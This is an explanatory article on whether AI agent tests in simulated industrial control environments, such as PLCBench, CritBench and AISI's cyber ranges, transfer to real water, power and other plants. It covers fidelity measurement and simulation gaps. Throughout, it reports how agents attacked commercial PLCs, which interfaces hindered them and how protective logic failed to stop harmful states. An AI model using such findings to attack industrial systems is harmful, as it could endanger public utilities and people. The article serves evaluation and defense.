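# How far agent evaluations in simulated industrial control environments transfer to real facilities

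## Industrial control systems, test environments and what transfer means

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, networks and devices that runs an industrial process, such as a water works, an electrical substation or a chemical plant. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), which covers all computing equipment that monitors and controls physical equipment, including building heating and railways. Researchers have begun to test what AI agents can do to these systems and with them. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Most tests use copies or simulations, because a mistake at a working plant can injure people or cut off a town's water. Transfer is how far a result from such a test environment holds at a real facility.

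### One control loop

In a small town's water system, for example, a pump refills a tank as people use the water. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that does little except read sensors, run its control program and command equipment. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level that the engineers want, and turns the pump on or off. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. In its 2023 guide to OT security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls a device in the pump's role an "actuator" and an arrangement in which the output feeds back into the input a "closed loop".

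A PLC completes one round of reading, computing and commanding in a few milliseconds, according to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (Conti, Donadel and Turrin, 2021). The water in the tank responds far more slowly. This matters for any test because a PLC can accept a new value from the network without affecting the tank. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real controllers, gives three reasons: the value may have no part in the process, the control program may overwrite it, or its effect may be too weak to last.

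The operator watches a screen, called a human-machine interface, that shows the current level, the recent trend and any alarms, and can use it to change the set point or control the pump by hand. There may also be a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the pump when the level passes a fixed limit. It is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a fault in the PLC does not disable it, though NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate. Full safety instrumented systems are typical of refineries, chemical plants and nuclear sites. A town's water tank might have only a cruder safeguard, a float switch that cuts the pump's power.

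### Why operators rarely allow experiments

Even harmless-looking tests have gone wrong on live systems. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, describes three incidents. In the first, a scan to identify the devices on a control network caused a nine-foot robot arm, whose controller was on standby, to swing about 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. A similar scan, run for an inventory at a chip factory, hung a production system and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. In the third, consultants hired to test a gas utility's office network strayed into the part connected to the control system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

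Duggan blames these accidents on old processors, slow networks and special-purpose software whose flaws stay hidden in regular use. Much control equipment stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, so the problem does not go away quickly. Operators also often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and rebooting a machine that has misbehaved, the usual cure in an office, may halt production. NIST therefore suggests a replicated, virtualised or simulated system as one alternative to the live one for penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses. Conti and colleagues point out that companies are wary even of sharing recordings from their plants, which could reveal trade secrets or weak points.

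The robot arm also shows how a simulation can miss real behavior, since someone modeling the arm would be very unlikely to think of making it move in response to a network scan.

### The kinds of test environment

Test environments differ in which parts of the tank system are real. The least realistic have no plant, only questions, files and recordings. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tests AI agents on digital substations, the switching stations of modern power grids. It includes 30 tasks on configuration files from real substation hardware and another 30 on recorded network traffic. In these tasks the material is real, but nothing responds to the agent. The equivalent for the tank would be to give the agent a day's log of level readings and ask what went wrong at noon.

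The remaining 21 *CritBench* tasks use a software-only simulation, in which the agent interacts with a running server that uses genuine industrial communication software. The circuit breaker behind the server is an entry in a data record that changes when the right message arrives, and the simulation does not model electric current. Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot replace research on the manufacturers' own device software. Other software-only simulations do model the physics, which for a water tank may take a single equation.

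A cyber range is an isolated network of machines on which people or agents practise attack or defence for a score. The computers and their weaknesses are largely real, but the organisation around them is simulated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has two ranges. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to overrun, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on operational technology (OT). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* states that the ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and do not penalise the agent for actions that would set off an alert.

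Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses a real controller. For the tank, a real PLC would run its own program, but a computer would replace the level sensor and calculate how much water there ought to be. Zhou and colleagues built *PLCBench* this way, with four commercial PLCs and four simulated processes, so the controllers' quirks are real. The processes are reduced-order models, which keep the main dynamics and drop the rest.

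A physical testbed runs real water through what is usually a scaled-down plant with real sensors, pumps and controllers. Conti and colleagues say that physical testbeds produce more reliable data but cost more. Their scale, the age of their equipment and their setting are still artificial. They don't supply a town, and they often have no shift of operators with other things to do.

Digital twins fit awkwardly at the end of this list. A digital twin is a model of one particular physical system, kept up to date with data from it. It may contain no hardware, yet it can match a specific tank, with its worn pump and morning peak, better than a laboratory full of equipment can. Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, found no agreed definition of the term. They think the technology differs from older modelling because it monitors the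 real object and updates the model as it goes. Once an agent under test does something in the twin that nobody does at the plant, the plant's data no longer describe the same situation, and the twin becomes an ordinary simulation that started from a very close match to the plant.

### Two uses of agent tests

Most of the agents in these tests have the same basic design. A language model receives a task and a set of tools, and picks one action per turn. A separate program carries out the action and returns the outcome, which the model uses to pick its next action. The software, tools and instructions around the model are called its scaffold, and test results always depend on both the model and the scaffold.

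Some tests, such as *PLCBench* and the AISI ranges, measure whether an agent could attack a plant. The purpose of such tests can be defensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes work in which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US had Claude emulate attacks on a cyber-physical model of a water treatment plant. The aim was to let defenders find blind spots, make changes and run the same attack again.

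The other use is to measure whether an agent could run a plant or help to run it. An agent might only advise the tank's operator or tune the pump. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) proposes a larger role, in which agents build the control system for a task, deploy it, monitor it and revise its logic when the task changes. Whatever they altered would be validated again before going back into service. The paper includes a physical demonstration.

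If a simulated plant is easier than the real one, an attack test overstates the danger, which errs on the side of caution. A test of an operating agent in the same plant overstates the agent's competence, which may lead a facility to give it control of real equipment. Attackers also need less reliability than operators: an attacker that succeeds in three attempts out of ten is a serious threat, while an operator that fails that often is useless. Even one operator failure in a thousand runs might be too many, and a test of ten or even a hundred runs would probably not reveal it.

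Attack tests can also understate an agent's ability. AISI capped each run on its ranges at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and performance was still rising at the cap, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better than the score suggests.

### Fidelity and validity

A more realistic test environment does not always give better evidence. Fidelity is how closely the environment matches the real system in some stated respect. Validity is whether the result supports the particular claim somebody wants to base on it. The tank shows how a test can be high in one and low in the other.

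Suppose the water company wants to know how long an operator has to react if the pump sticks on, with one metre of room left above the alarm level. A one-line model is enough:

rate of rise = (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area of the tank

If the floor area is 50 square metres and inflow exceeds outflow by 0.05 cubic metres per second, the water rises a millimetre per second, and the operator has about 17 minutes before it has risen a metre. The model leaves out the PLC, the network and the pipes, but adding them would hardly change that time.

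Now suppose a laboratory builds the tank at full size, with the same pump and the same make of PLC, and lets an agent run it for a week without a fault. The company wants to know how the agent would cope with a level sensor whose readings slowly drift. If the replica's sensor is new and never drifts, the test provides almost no evidence about this, despite the full-size tank and matching equipment. An attack test on the same replica could be just as misleading if the builders had left out the float switch.

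Surveys of testbeds tend to treat fidelity as a property of the testbed itself. *Application Perspective on Cybersecurity Testbed for Industrial Control Systems* (Pospisil, Blazek and colleagues, 2021) awards three points for a physical replica, two for a virtual or hybrid one and one for a simulation, then a point each for drawing on experts or experience and for following standards. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is mainly to find good data for training intrusion detectors. But the one-line tank could score at most three out of five, and the full-size replica could score five, regardless of which of the two questions the company was asking.

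Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, failed to complete Cooling Tower in AISI's testing. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, and AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking OT. Putting an IT network in front of the control system is realistic, since many real intrusions would have to cross one, but it made the range a poor measure of OT skill for any model that could not get across. AISI later found that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Those successes are much more informative than the earlier failure, because an agent must complete every step to finish the range, whereas a failure is evidence only about the step where it stopped.

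### What exactly is supposed to transfer

People who ask whether a test result "transfers" can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different statistical comparison between the test environment and the real facility.

Transfer may mean that the success rate carries over to real facilities. In *PLCBench*, agents reached and sustained their physical objective in 75 of 240 runs, or 31.3%. This is not an estimate of the chance of success at a real plant, because it averages over five models, four controllers and four processes in proportions that the experimenters chose. Every run also began with the agent able to reach the PLC over the network, access that an attacker at a real site would first have to gain. Success also varied with how much of the process the agent could see. Among runs in which the agent had changed a value that the process actually used, 44.2% went on to achieve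 the full objective with a limited view of the process, and 64.0% with a richer one. A plant that reveals more or less than the simulation did would therefore have a different rate.

A ranking of models is a weaker claim and might survive where the rate does not. If every agent does half as well at a real site, the best is still the best. Rankings can be fragile too, though. Keppler and colleagues ran the live *CritBench* tasks with a basic scaffold and again with one that had special tools for substation protocols:

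| Model | Basic scaffold | With protocol tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

GPT-5.1 ranks first both times, but the order below it changes. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, drops from third to last, and the two models that had ranked lowest move ahead of both smaller GPT-5 models. With only 21 live tasks, the narrow gaps mean little, but a rise from 25.5% to 82.4% is too large to be noise. Changing the tools within one simulation was enough to reorder the models, so moving to a real substation could reorder them too.

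Finally, a *kind* of failure may transfer. In *PLCBench*, 98 runs ended before the agent had obtained a single valid reading from the controller. Another 62 changed a value that the process used but then failed to sustain the physical objective. Very few stopped between these two points. The first kind of failure arose from interacting with real commercial controllers, so it is reasonable to expect it at plants that use the same ones. The second depended on simulated physics, so we can be less confident that it would transfer. In *CritBench*, some models fell into repetitive loops when a tool returned unfamiliar data or failed silently, which is also relevant to agents that operate a plant. A water company would want to know about these loops before letting an agent control the pump, even if it couldn't tell how often they would occur on site.

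## How faithful industrial testbeds and digital twins have been shown to be

A test result is more likely to hold at a real facility if the test environment behaves like the facility in the respects that matter to the test. Builders of industrial testbeds have rarely published measurements of this similarity. When they have, they have often compared the testbed with other laboratory equipment rather than a real facility.

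### What builders report

*A Survey of Industrial Control System Testbeds* (Holm, Karresand and colleagues, 2015) searched 1,335 articles and found 30 testbeds, five of which were only planned. For 19 of the 30, the articles did not discuss fidelity. The builders of another four had followed published standards, such as NIST's, and the builders of the remaining seven said they had based theirs on real systems. The link to a real system was sometimes weak. One builder had copied a small part of an actual power network, but another relied on "discussions with some industry partners and on our own experience".

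Only two of the testbeds had specific measures of fidelity. A team at Mississippi State University used 11 measures of network traffic, such as packet size and the time between messages, to compare attacks on its simulated components with attacks on real ones. A team at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre checked whether its testbed could calculate fast enough to keep up with seven physical processes. It kept up with six, but the seventh, a standard model of a large power grid, needed a result within 24 milliseconds and the testbed took 155. Publishing this failure is useful because it lets other researchers know not to trust that testbed for fast events on that grid.

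Twelve of the 30 testbeds came with a description of how the builders had represented the physical process, and all twelve used a simulation. The network is also hard to copy. Holm and colleagues describe an Iowa State University study of tools for mapping control networks. The tools worked well on ordinary Windows machines but poorly on PLCs. One widely used scanner could not identify 53 of the 157 open ports, the numbered channels through which devices accept connections, so a builder who relied on such a scan could unknowingly leave out a third of them.

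A second count came in 2021, when Ani and Watson, in *What Makes an Industrial Control System Security Testbed Credible and Acceptable?*, reviewed 41 papers from a search covering 2008 to 2019. Converted from percentages, their results on how builders evaluated their testbeds are:

| Evaluation | Papers |
|---|---|
| None mentioned | 23 |
| Against a standard or reference model | 8 |
| Against the builders' own requirements | 6 |
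| Against earlier published work | 2 |
| Against a real ICS | 1 |
| Against an architecture with no reference given | 1 |

Seventeen of the 41 papers mentioned fidelity as a feature, but far fewer checked it against a real control system.

The fall in the non-reporting rate from 63% in the first survey to 56% in the second is not evidence of progress, because the surveys cover overlapping periods and measured different things. Holm and colleagues asked whether builders discussed fidelity, whereas Ani and Watson asked whether they reported any evaluation. Ani and Watson also misdescribe the earlier survey, writing that its 30 testbeds emphasised fidelity more than safe execution, when Holm and colleagues had found close to the opposite.

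Some recent testbed builders are more explicit about fidelity. *CoFacS* (2025), which simulates a complete factory with its controllers and network, states that virtual testbeds must be validated against a real system and presents its own validation. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) ties the fidelity needed to the purpose of the research. It recommends real devices and processes for research on detecting anomalies in operating data, but uses a digital twin for its own testbed, which emulates long, multi-stage intrusions. It also lists high fidelity as a general advantage of digital twins, but this is an assumption until someone compares a given twin with its original. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (2026) sorts digital twins by their cybersecurity purpose, which helps researchers find a suitable one but does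 not show how closely it matches a real system.

At least some builders in 2025 and 2026 plainly state the need for validation. It is much less clear whether typical practice has improved. Finding out would take a new count like the two earlier ones, because a few papers aren't enough to show it.

### Schemes for judging a testbed

A shared scoring scheme might push builders to measure fidelity if they do not do so on their own. *ICS-CTM2* (Bhattacharya, Hyder and Govindarasu, 2022) adapts a scheme that US electric utilities use to rate their own cybersecurity. It assigns a testbed a maturity level from 0 to 3 in each of five domains: architecture, fidelity, scale, cost and application. A testbed must meet every criterion at a level to earn it. PowerCyber, a smart-grid testbed at the authors' own university, earned level 2 in architecture because it met all nine criteria for that level but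 not all 21 for level 3.

Bhattacharya and colleagues define fidelity by reference to a real ICS, but they rate a testbed on how it was built, that is, whether its process, communication protocols and infrastructure are physical, virtual or simulated. The method, as they describe it, does not require measurements from a working plant. They also count repeatability, usability and safe operation among the properties that affect fidelity, though a testbed can be safe and repeatable but still inaccurate. Under this method, as under the scoring system of Pospisil and colleagues, a copy of the town water tank could rate well for its real PLC and physical pump even if that pump filled the tank twice as fast as the town's does.

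Ani and Watson also propose a five-part framework. It asks builders to state the testbed's objectives, how they implemented it, which parts of a control system it covers, which operational characteristics it has and how they evaluated it. Evaluation has three levels. Verification is proof from the builders, validation is proof from somebody else, and accreditation is an endorsement by a public institution or a standards or certification body. None of the testbeds in the 41 papers had been accredited. Builders can validate a testbed by having it compared with either a real ICS or a standard, so validation doesn't require comparison with a real plant. Ani and Watson even suggest that builders can demonstrate fidelity by defining their simulation approach. That seems too generous, since a description of how somebody built a model is not evidence that the model is accurate.

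Measuring fidelity against a real plant can be impractical. Many testbeds represent a type of facility rather than a particular one, and operators are reluctant to share recordings. *Security-Enhancing Digital Twins* (2023) adds that some twins exist before the physical system does, so there is nothing to record yet. In such cases, it treats engineering specifications as a pragmatic basis for measuring fidelity. This would reveal where a twin departs from the specifications, but it would miss differences between the specifications and the actual plant.

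More demanding procedures exist in neighbouring fields. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026), which concerns networks of small connected devices rather than industrial plants, sets out five steps:

1. Choose the measures that matter for the intended use, such as delay or lost packets, and set a tolerance for each.
2. Run the same test at the same time on the physical network and on the twin.
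3. Decide before collecting any data which runs will count as failed.
4. Take all measurements with a single script and keep the raw output.
5. Compare the two sets of results and state whether each tolerance was met.

Little of this is specific to networks. The tolerance is important because without one, a builder could call any testbed "similar". An industrial testbed would also need tolerances for physical quantities such as water level. In *Review of design elements within power infrastructure cyber–physical test beds*, Vaagensmith, Singh and colleagues (2021) looked at validation methods from cyber-physical systems generally and discussed how deliberately injecting faults might help validate a power-grid testbed.

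### One water system built three ways

In the most detailed side-by-side comparison, Robles-Durazno, Moradpoor and colleagues at Edinburgh Napier University built the same small water supply system three times (*Implementation and Evaluation of Physical, Hybrid, and Virtual Testbeds for Cybersecurity Analysis*, 2021).

The physical version was a laboratory rig with two tanks. A pump lifted water from one tank, representing the natural water table, into the other, representing a town's reservoir. A valve let water out according to a daily pattern of demand, and a commercial PLC ran the pump to hold the reservoir at its set point. The hybrid version kept a real PLC but replaced the rig with a computer model, which the researchers built from the rig's data sheet and measurements of its tanks. A program passed readings and commands between the PLC and the model. The virtual version was entirely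 software, with a block of code replacing the PLC.

The researchers ran the physical and hybrid versions at the same time. In normal operation both reservoirs stayed steady at the set point. They then made two kinds of change, as an attacker with access to the control network might:

| Condition | Physical rig | Hybrid version |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Level steady | Level steady |
| Altered set point | Level moves to the new value | Almost the same, with different overshoot |
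| Falsified level reading | Level rises or falls | Tank overflows or empties |

Robles-Durazno and colleagues attribute the difference in the last row to the intermediary program. It added a small delay, which did not matter in normal operation but let the false readings fully control the model. The hybrid version therefore exaggerated the attack's effect on the water because of the link between the controller and the model rather than the model's physics. On the rig, a long attack of this kind could have overheated the pump, a risk that scoring the attack by water level alone would not have shown.

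The link also made the hybrid version easier to attack than the rig, because the researchers had to turn off one of the PLC's protections against tampering to connect it to the model. Hardware-in-the-loop tests of AI agents, including *PLCBench*, also have to connect a real controller to a simulated process, so it is worth checking what the connection changed in each test.

The virtual version had no PLC to attack, so the researchers imitated the attacks by changing values in the simulation. When they raised the set point by two litres, the simulated pump sped up until the level reached the new value, and when they lowered it by six, the pump stopped until the level had fallen far enough. A simpler version reduced the rig to one equation relating pump speed to water level. It ignored the town's demand for water, and the water level in its tank fell at a constant rate.

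The computer model also had no level sensor and used the simulated tank's level directly, whereas the rig measured its water level with an ultrasonic device. Like a replica tank whose sensor never drifts, the model therefore can't show the effects of sensor drift.

This is one experiment on one rig, and it has two large limitations. The paper shows the comparison as graphs without error statistics, so "almost the same" is a judgement made by eye. The physical version was also itself a model, with pipes less than two centimetres wide, so the study does not show how well either the rig or the simulation matches a town's water supply. It does show that a simulation can match a laboratory rig in normal operation and then diverge from it under attack.

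Robles-Durazno and colleagues conclude that software cannot reproduce the physical behaviour of sensors and actuators, but their experiment does not support so general a claim. A modeller can add noise, delay and wear to a simulation, and their model left some of these out. Holm and colleagues thought simulated field devices were good enough for most testbed purposes. They made an exception for finding flaws in software and hardware, where a simulation fails because it does not run the real device's code.

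Alves, Das and Morris (2016), in *Virtualization of Industrial Control System Testbeds for Cybersecurity*, also compared the effects of cyberattacks on a virtual SCADA testbed and a physical one. (SCADA, or supervisory control and data acquisition, is the layer from which operators watch and direct equipment, often spread over a wide area.) They reasoned that researchers draw all their conclusions from the testbed, so it has to be validated against a physical model. Here too, the physical system was a testbed, not a working facility.

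### Measuring a twin against its original

A digital twin should be easier to check, because it copies a particular system. However, *Security-Enhancing Digital Twins* finds that people define a twin's fidelity only vaguely, as how closely it resembles its counterpart, which makes it harder to measure. In *Measuring the Fidelity of a Physical and a Digital Twin*, Muñoz, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) offer a definite procedure, borrowed from biology, where researchers line up two strands of DNA to see which parts correspond.

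The main example is an elevator at the University of Mondragon in Spain and a commercial simulator set up to imitate it. The aim was to test whether the simulator reproduced the elevator's acceleration well enough to judge passengers' comfort.

The real elevator and the simulated one were recorded making the same trip, from the fourth floor to the ground and back. Each recording was a series of snapshots taken at regular intervals, about 11 per second. There were 696 snapshots, and each held a time and an acceleration.

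**Decide how close is close enough.** The user sets a maximum acceptable distance for each quantity, normally two or three times the accuracy of the instrument. The accelerometer was accurate to 0.05 metres per second squared (m/s²), so the researchers chose 0.15. Two snapshots then receive a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (difference ÷ maximum acceptable distance)

If the elevator accelerates at 0.70 m/s² and the twin at 0.76, the difference is 0.06 and the score is 0.6. If the difference exceeds 0.15, the score is zero.

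An algorithm aligns the two recordings by finding the pairing of snapshots with the highest total score while keeping both recordings in order. It can leave a snapshot unpaired, which creates a gap and incurs a penalty. Starting a new gap carries a larger penalty than extending an existing one, so the alignment tends to have one long gap rather than many short ones, and a late start shows up as a single gap. Aligning by similarity rather than by clock time matters here because a person started the real elevator by hand.

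The elevator was not changing speed for about 90% of the trip. Matching a reading of 0 with one of 0.005 scored 0.97, so the algorithm favored matching two stretches of constant speed over matching two slightly different accelerations. In one run, this left the whole downward journey unmatched. The researchers fixed the problem by cutting the weight of near-zero readings to 0.005.

The comparison gives three results. One is the number of matched snapshots as a percentage of all snapshots in the longer recording, and the other two are the largest and average differences between matched snapshots. As a rule of thumb, Muñoz and colleagues treat a twin as unfaithful if less than 90% of snapshots match. If more than 95% match, they consider the twin well enough aligned to judge by the differences. They stress that users must set their own limits.

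In one run, the elevator simulator matched 94% of snapshots. The largest difference in acceleration was 0.12 m/s², and the average was about 0.05 m/s². The simulator did not reproduce a small bump in acceleration that softens each stop in the real elevator, which is a limitation because the study was about comfort.

The three results have to be read together because the largest and average differences cover only matched snapshots. When the researchers inserted false bursts of acceleration into the elevator's recording, the share of matched snapshots fell from 94% to 75%, but the largest and average differences did not change. A builder who published only the average difference could therefore make a twin with large errors look excellent.

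Muñoz and colleagues applied the method to three more systems: a heated box that serves as an incubator, a cheap robot arm and a Lego car.

| System | Test | Snapshots matched |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator, commercial simulator | Down and up four floors | 94% |
| Elevator, simpler model | The same | 83% |
| Incubator, detailed model | Long heating cycles | 97–98% |
| Incubator, detailed model | Short heating cycles | 89–92% |
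| Incubator, simple model | Long heating cycles | 72–77% |
| Incubator, simple model | Short heating cycles | 86–89% |
| Robot arm | Slow, simple moves | 91–92% |
| Robot arm | Picking up and moving an object | 78–79% |
| Lego car | Driving and turning | 70% |

The incubator shows why a plant operator would want to know which conditions a twin has passed in, since a single fidelity score would mislead. With the heater on for 30 seconds and off for 20, the detailed model's average error was only about 0.1°C. With the heater on for three seconds and off for two, the researchers judged the same model unfaithful, though by their own figures the result was borderline. The simple model did better on the short cycles than on the long ones.

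Other methods of aligning recordings can hide such problems. Dynamic time warping, a common one, can pair one snapshot with many and never leaves any out, so its match rate is always 100%. On the elevator, it paired a single snapshot with 28% of the other recording. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) describes an earlier use of it on a laboratory-scale factory with two workers and two conveyors.

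None of the four systems Muñoz and colleagues studied is an industrial plant, and they acknowledge that the method needs trials in industry. They also question whether a series of snapshots can properly represent highly dynamic systems, including those that involve fluids or people, and a waterworks involves both.

Because the method lines up recordings by similarity, a twin that runs a steady second late loses only the few snapshots in the opening gap and can still score well. That is reasonable for an elevator recording, but in a control loop a small delay can change the outcome, as the Napier experiment showed. A user would therefore need to look at the gaps as well as the percentage.

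The method also needs a recording of the real system in the situation of interest. Plants have few recordings of serious faults and may have none of a successful attack. A twin tested only on routine operation can therefore get an excellent score, as the Napier hybrid probably would have.

Newer work deals with part of this. *Towards Measuring Digital Twins Fidelity at Runtime* (Muñoz, Troya and Vallecillo, 2024) adapts the alignment to check the most recent snapshots while the twin is running, which could show when the twin starts to drift from its plant. A system's output depends on the time, its current state and possibly what somebody has just done to it. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) argues for tests that take these conditions into account, which give stronger assurance than a comparison of overall results. For example, a twin of the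 water tank might have the right average level over a week and still be wrong every morning when people shower. Neither approach supplies recordings of events that have not happened.

### What attack detectors can and cannot tell us

Many researchers use testbeds to develop intrusion detectors, programs that monitor a control system's traffic or sensor readings and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Trying these detectors outside the testbeds might seem a good indirect test of how faithful the testbeds are.

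One of the most popular sources of data is the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore, a small physical plant that produces five gallons of filtered water a minute. Its dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks, in 36 scenarios. A detector could score well on it by learning to recognise those 36 attacks, or patterns specific to that plant, and still be of little use against a new attack or at another site. Conti and colleagues found no agreed method for testing detectors. For example, some researchers may use single attacks and others the whole dataset, which makes their scores hard to compare.

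Robles-Durazno and colleagues consider it unsafe to rely on detectors developed in virtual environments. Their concern is reasonable, given how differently their versions of the testbed behaved under attack. But the evidence is indirect, because they compared the testbeds with each other without testing whether a detector developed on one worked on another.

Even that trial would be easy to misread. If a detector learns from some of the Singapore attacks and misses others on the same testbed, the fault lies with the detector or its training, because the plant has not changed. If it raises false alarms at another water works, the two plants may have different pumps and routines, and the testbed could still be an accurate copy of a third plant. To find a fault in the testbed itself, a researcher would have to run the same detector through the same events on the testbed and on the facility it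 copies.

Good scores are also ambiguous. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* describes a digital twin of an industrial filling plant that is used both to generate artificial attack data and to evaluate detectors. If a detector is trained and tested on the same twin, any error in the twin affects both steps and won't show up in the score.

Detector results are also only a loose guide to how AI agents will perform. A detector learns what is normal from its training recordings, while an agent built on a language model has general knowledge and can gather information before it acts. An agent might therefore do well at a second plant where a detector failed. Wrong physics in the testbed, however, can distort the results of both.

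## Where working facilities differ from their simulations

Builders have rarely compared a testbed with a working plant, so there are few measurements of how much the two differ. Evaluators can often still work out whether a particular difference raises or lowers an agent's score. A simulation is easier than the plant if it leaves out something that would have stopped the agent, and harder if it leaves out something that would have helped. The same omission can affect an agent that attacks the plant differently from one that runs it.

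### Devices and timing

Software-only simulations often replace controllers with a program that uses one common, well-documented protocol. Real sites mix several makes of equipment, some with proprietary protocols. According to NIST, many older systems may also contain hardware and software that the manufacturer no longer supports.

Zhou and colleagues measured what a simpler interface does to an attack test. Besides their 240 runs on four commercial PLCs, they ran the same five models on the same four processes 60 times with a software controller and a single standard protocol. An agent's success rate is the product of two shares:

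success rate = share of runs that change a value the process uses × share of those runs that then achieve the objective

| Controller | Change a relevant value | Then achieve the objective | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Commercial PLCs | 57.1% | 54.7% | 31.3% |

The whole drop comes from agents getting past the interface less often on the real controllers. Once past it, they did about as well as on the software controller.

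Two of the four PLCs accounted for nearly all of the loss. Agents obtained a valid reading in 118 of 120 runs on the easier pair but in only 24 of 120 on the harder pair. Each protocol appeared on only one PLC, so the experiment can't separate the protocol's effect from that of the PLC's other features. The result also depends heavily on the model. On the harder pair, GPT 5.5 obtained a reading in 16 of 24 runs, while three other models failed in all 72 of theirs. Zhou and colleagues therefore regard unfamiliar interfaces as a hindrance rather than a lasting barrier, and the gap will probably shrink as models improve.

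An operating agent should have less trouble with interfaces, because the plant's owner can supply the right software and settings. Fragile equipment is a bigger problem for it. In 2006, the operator of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant had to shut down a reactor by hand after PLCs stopped responding and two water pumps failed. In later tests, the devices crashed under heavy network traffic. The plant had duplicate PLCs, but both were on the same network. Agents often learn about a system by trial and error, which could easily produce traffic that old devices can't handle.

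A crash may be enough for an attacker who wants to stop production, but it would end an attempt to steer the process into a particular state. *PLCBench* provides little information about either case, because it capped traffic to each PLC at ten successful operations per second. The cap was a sensible way to keep the experiment running, but a real attacker need not limit traffic.

Some simulations also pause while the model chooses an action, which a real plant can't do. A language model may take several seconds to choose, whereas a PLC completes its cycle in milliseconds. Pausing makes the test easier for any agent that has to respond to a fast event, though it would hardly matter for something as slow as the town's water tank. *PLCBench* avoided the problem by running its processes in real time.

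### The physical process

Small errors in a model of the equipment can have large effects on the modelled process. Suppose the town's pump delivers 0.15 cubic metres per second when new and the town uses 0.10. The surplus of 0.05 raises the water in the 50-square-metre tank by a metre in about 17 minutes. If wear cuts the pump's output by a fifth, to 0.12, the surplus falls to 0.02 and the same rise takes about 42 minutes. A 20% error in the pump's output becomes a 60% error in the filling rate, because the filling rate depends on the difference between two larger flows.

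An operating agent that had practised only with the new pump might start filling the tank too late for the morning peak, because a worn pump fills it more slowly. Leaving out wear therefore makes the operating agent's test easier. It also makes an attacker's test easier if the aim is to overflow the tank, but harder if the aim is to empty it, since the tank would empty faster with a worn pump.

Noisy sensors make it harder for either kind of agent to tell whether an action worked. Simulations can include this noise, and *ICSSIM* (2022), a framework for building software testbeds, allows for sensor errors. But random noise is probably easier to cope with than the faults of a real site. NIST notes that processors in overheated rooms may keep running but produce intermittent errors, and a modeller would have to anticipate these errors to simulate them.

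Real processes also have many variables that affect one another, while reduced models keep only a few. In *PLCBench*, agents that had changed a relevant value then achieved the objective in 25 of 34 runs on a single tank but only 11 of 33 on four connected tanks. This suggests that simpler models make attack tests easier, but the four-tank objective was also stricter and required agents to control two levels at once, which may explain part of the difference.

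A strict objective can understate the danger, because an attacker who would settle for any disruption has an easier task than the one in the benchmark. Agents changed a relevant value in 137 runs on commercial PLCs. They held the process in an abnormal state for at least five seconds in 115 of those runs, but met the full objective for 30 seconds in only 75.

Slow processes complicate both kinds of test. When an effect appears long after the action that caused it, an agent may fail to connect the two. Partly for this reason, Zhou and colleagues designed their scaffold to preserve early actions in the agent's history. At a real plant, a slow response would also give staff more time to intervene. But an attacker there could wait for days, whereas each *PLCBench* run ended after an hour or 100 actions at most.

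The link between a real controller and a simulated process can also make an attack look more powerful than it is, as it did in the Edinburgh Napier water experiment.

### Protection

Simulations often leave out the equipment that limits damage when the ordinary controls fail, such as a safety instrumented system or the float switch on the town's tank. Leaving it out makes attacks easier, but it is hard to know by how much. *PLCBench* included protective logic in its controllers' programs, and agents still caused harmful states in all four processes. The logic mostly guarded against extreme values of individual variables, so it did not cover less extreme values or harmful combinations. Adding protection to a simulation might therefore not bring the agents' success rate close to zero.

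A float switch works regardless of what the PLC commands. Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of independent protection where the consequences are serious enough, but they did not test it.

The researchers also checked in advance that each harmful objective was achievable, using a script kept from the agents. Without this check, they could have blamed an agent for failing at an impossible task. But the check also means that every simulated plant had a harmful state an attacker could reach. At a real plant, an overflow pipe or an undersized pump might make the harmful outcome impossible.

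Leaving protection systems out of a simulation can lower or raise an operating agent's score. Without a float switch, the agent can lose marks for an overflow that the switch would have prevented. But protection systems also shut plants down unnecessarily. In 2008, somebody installed a software update on one computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system, and the safety systems responded to the missing data as if the cooling water had fallen, shutting the plant down for 48 hours. In a simulation without the safety systems, an agent that installed the same update would probably have received full marks.

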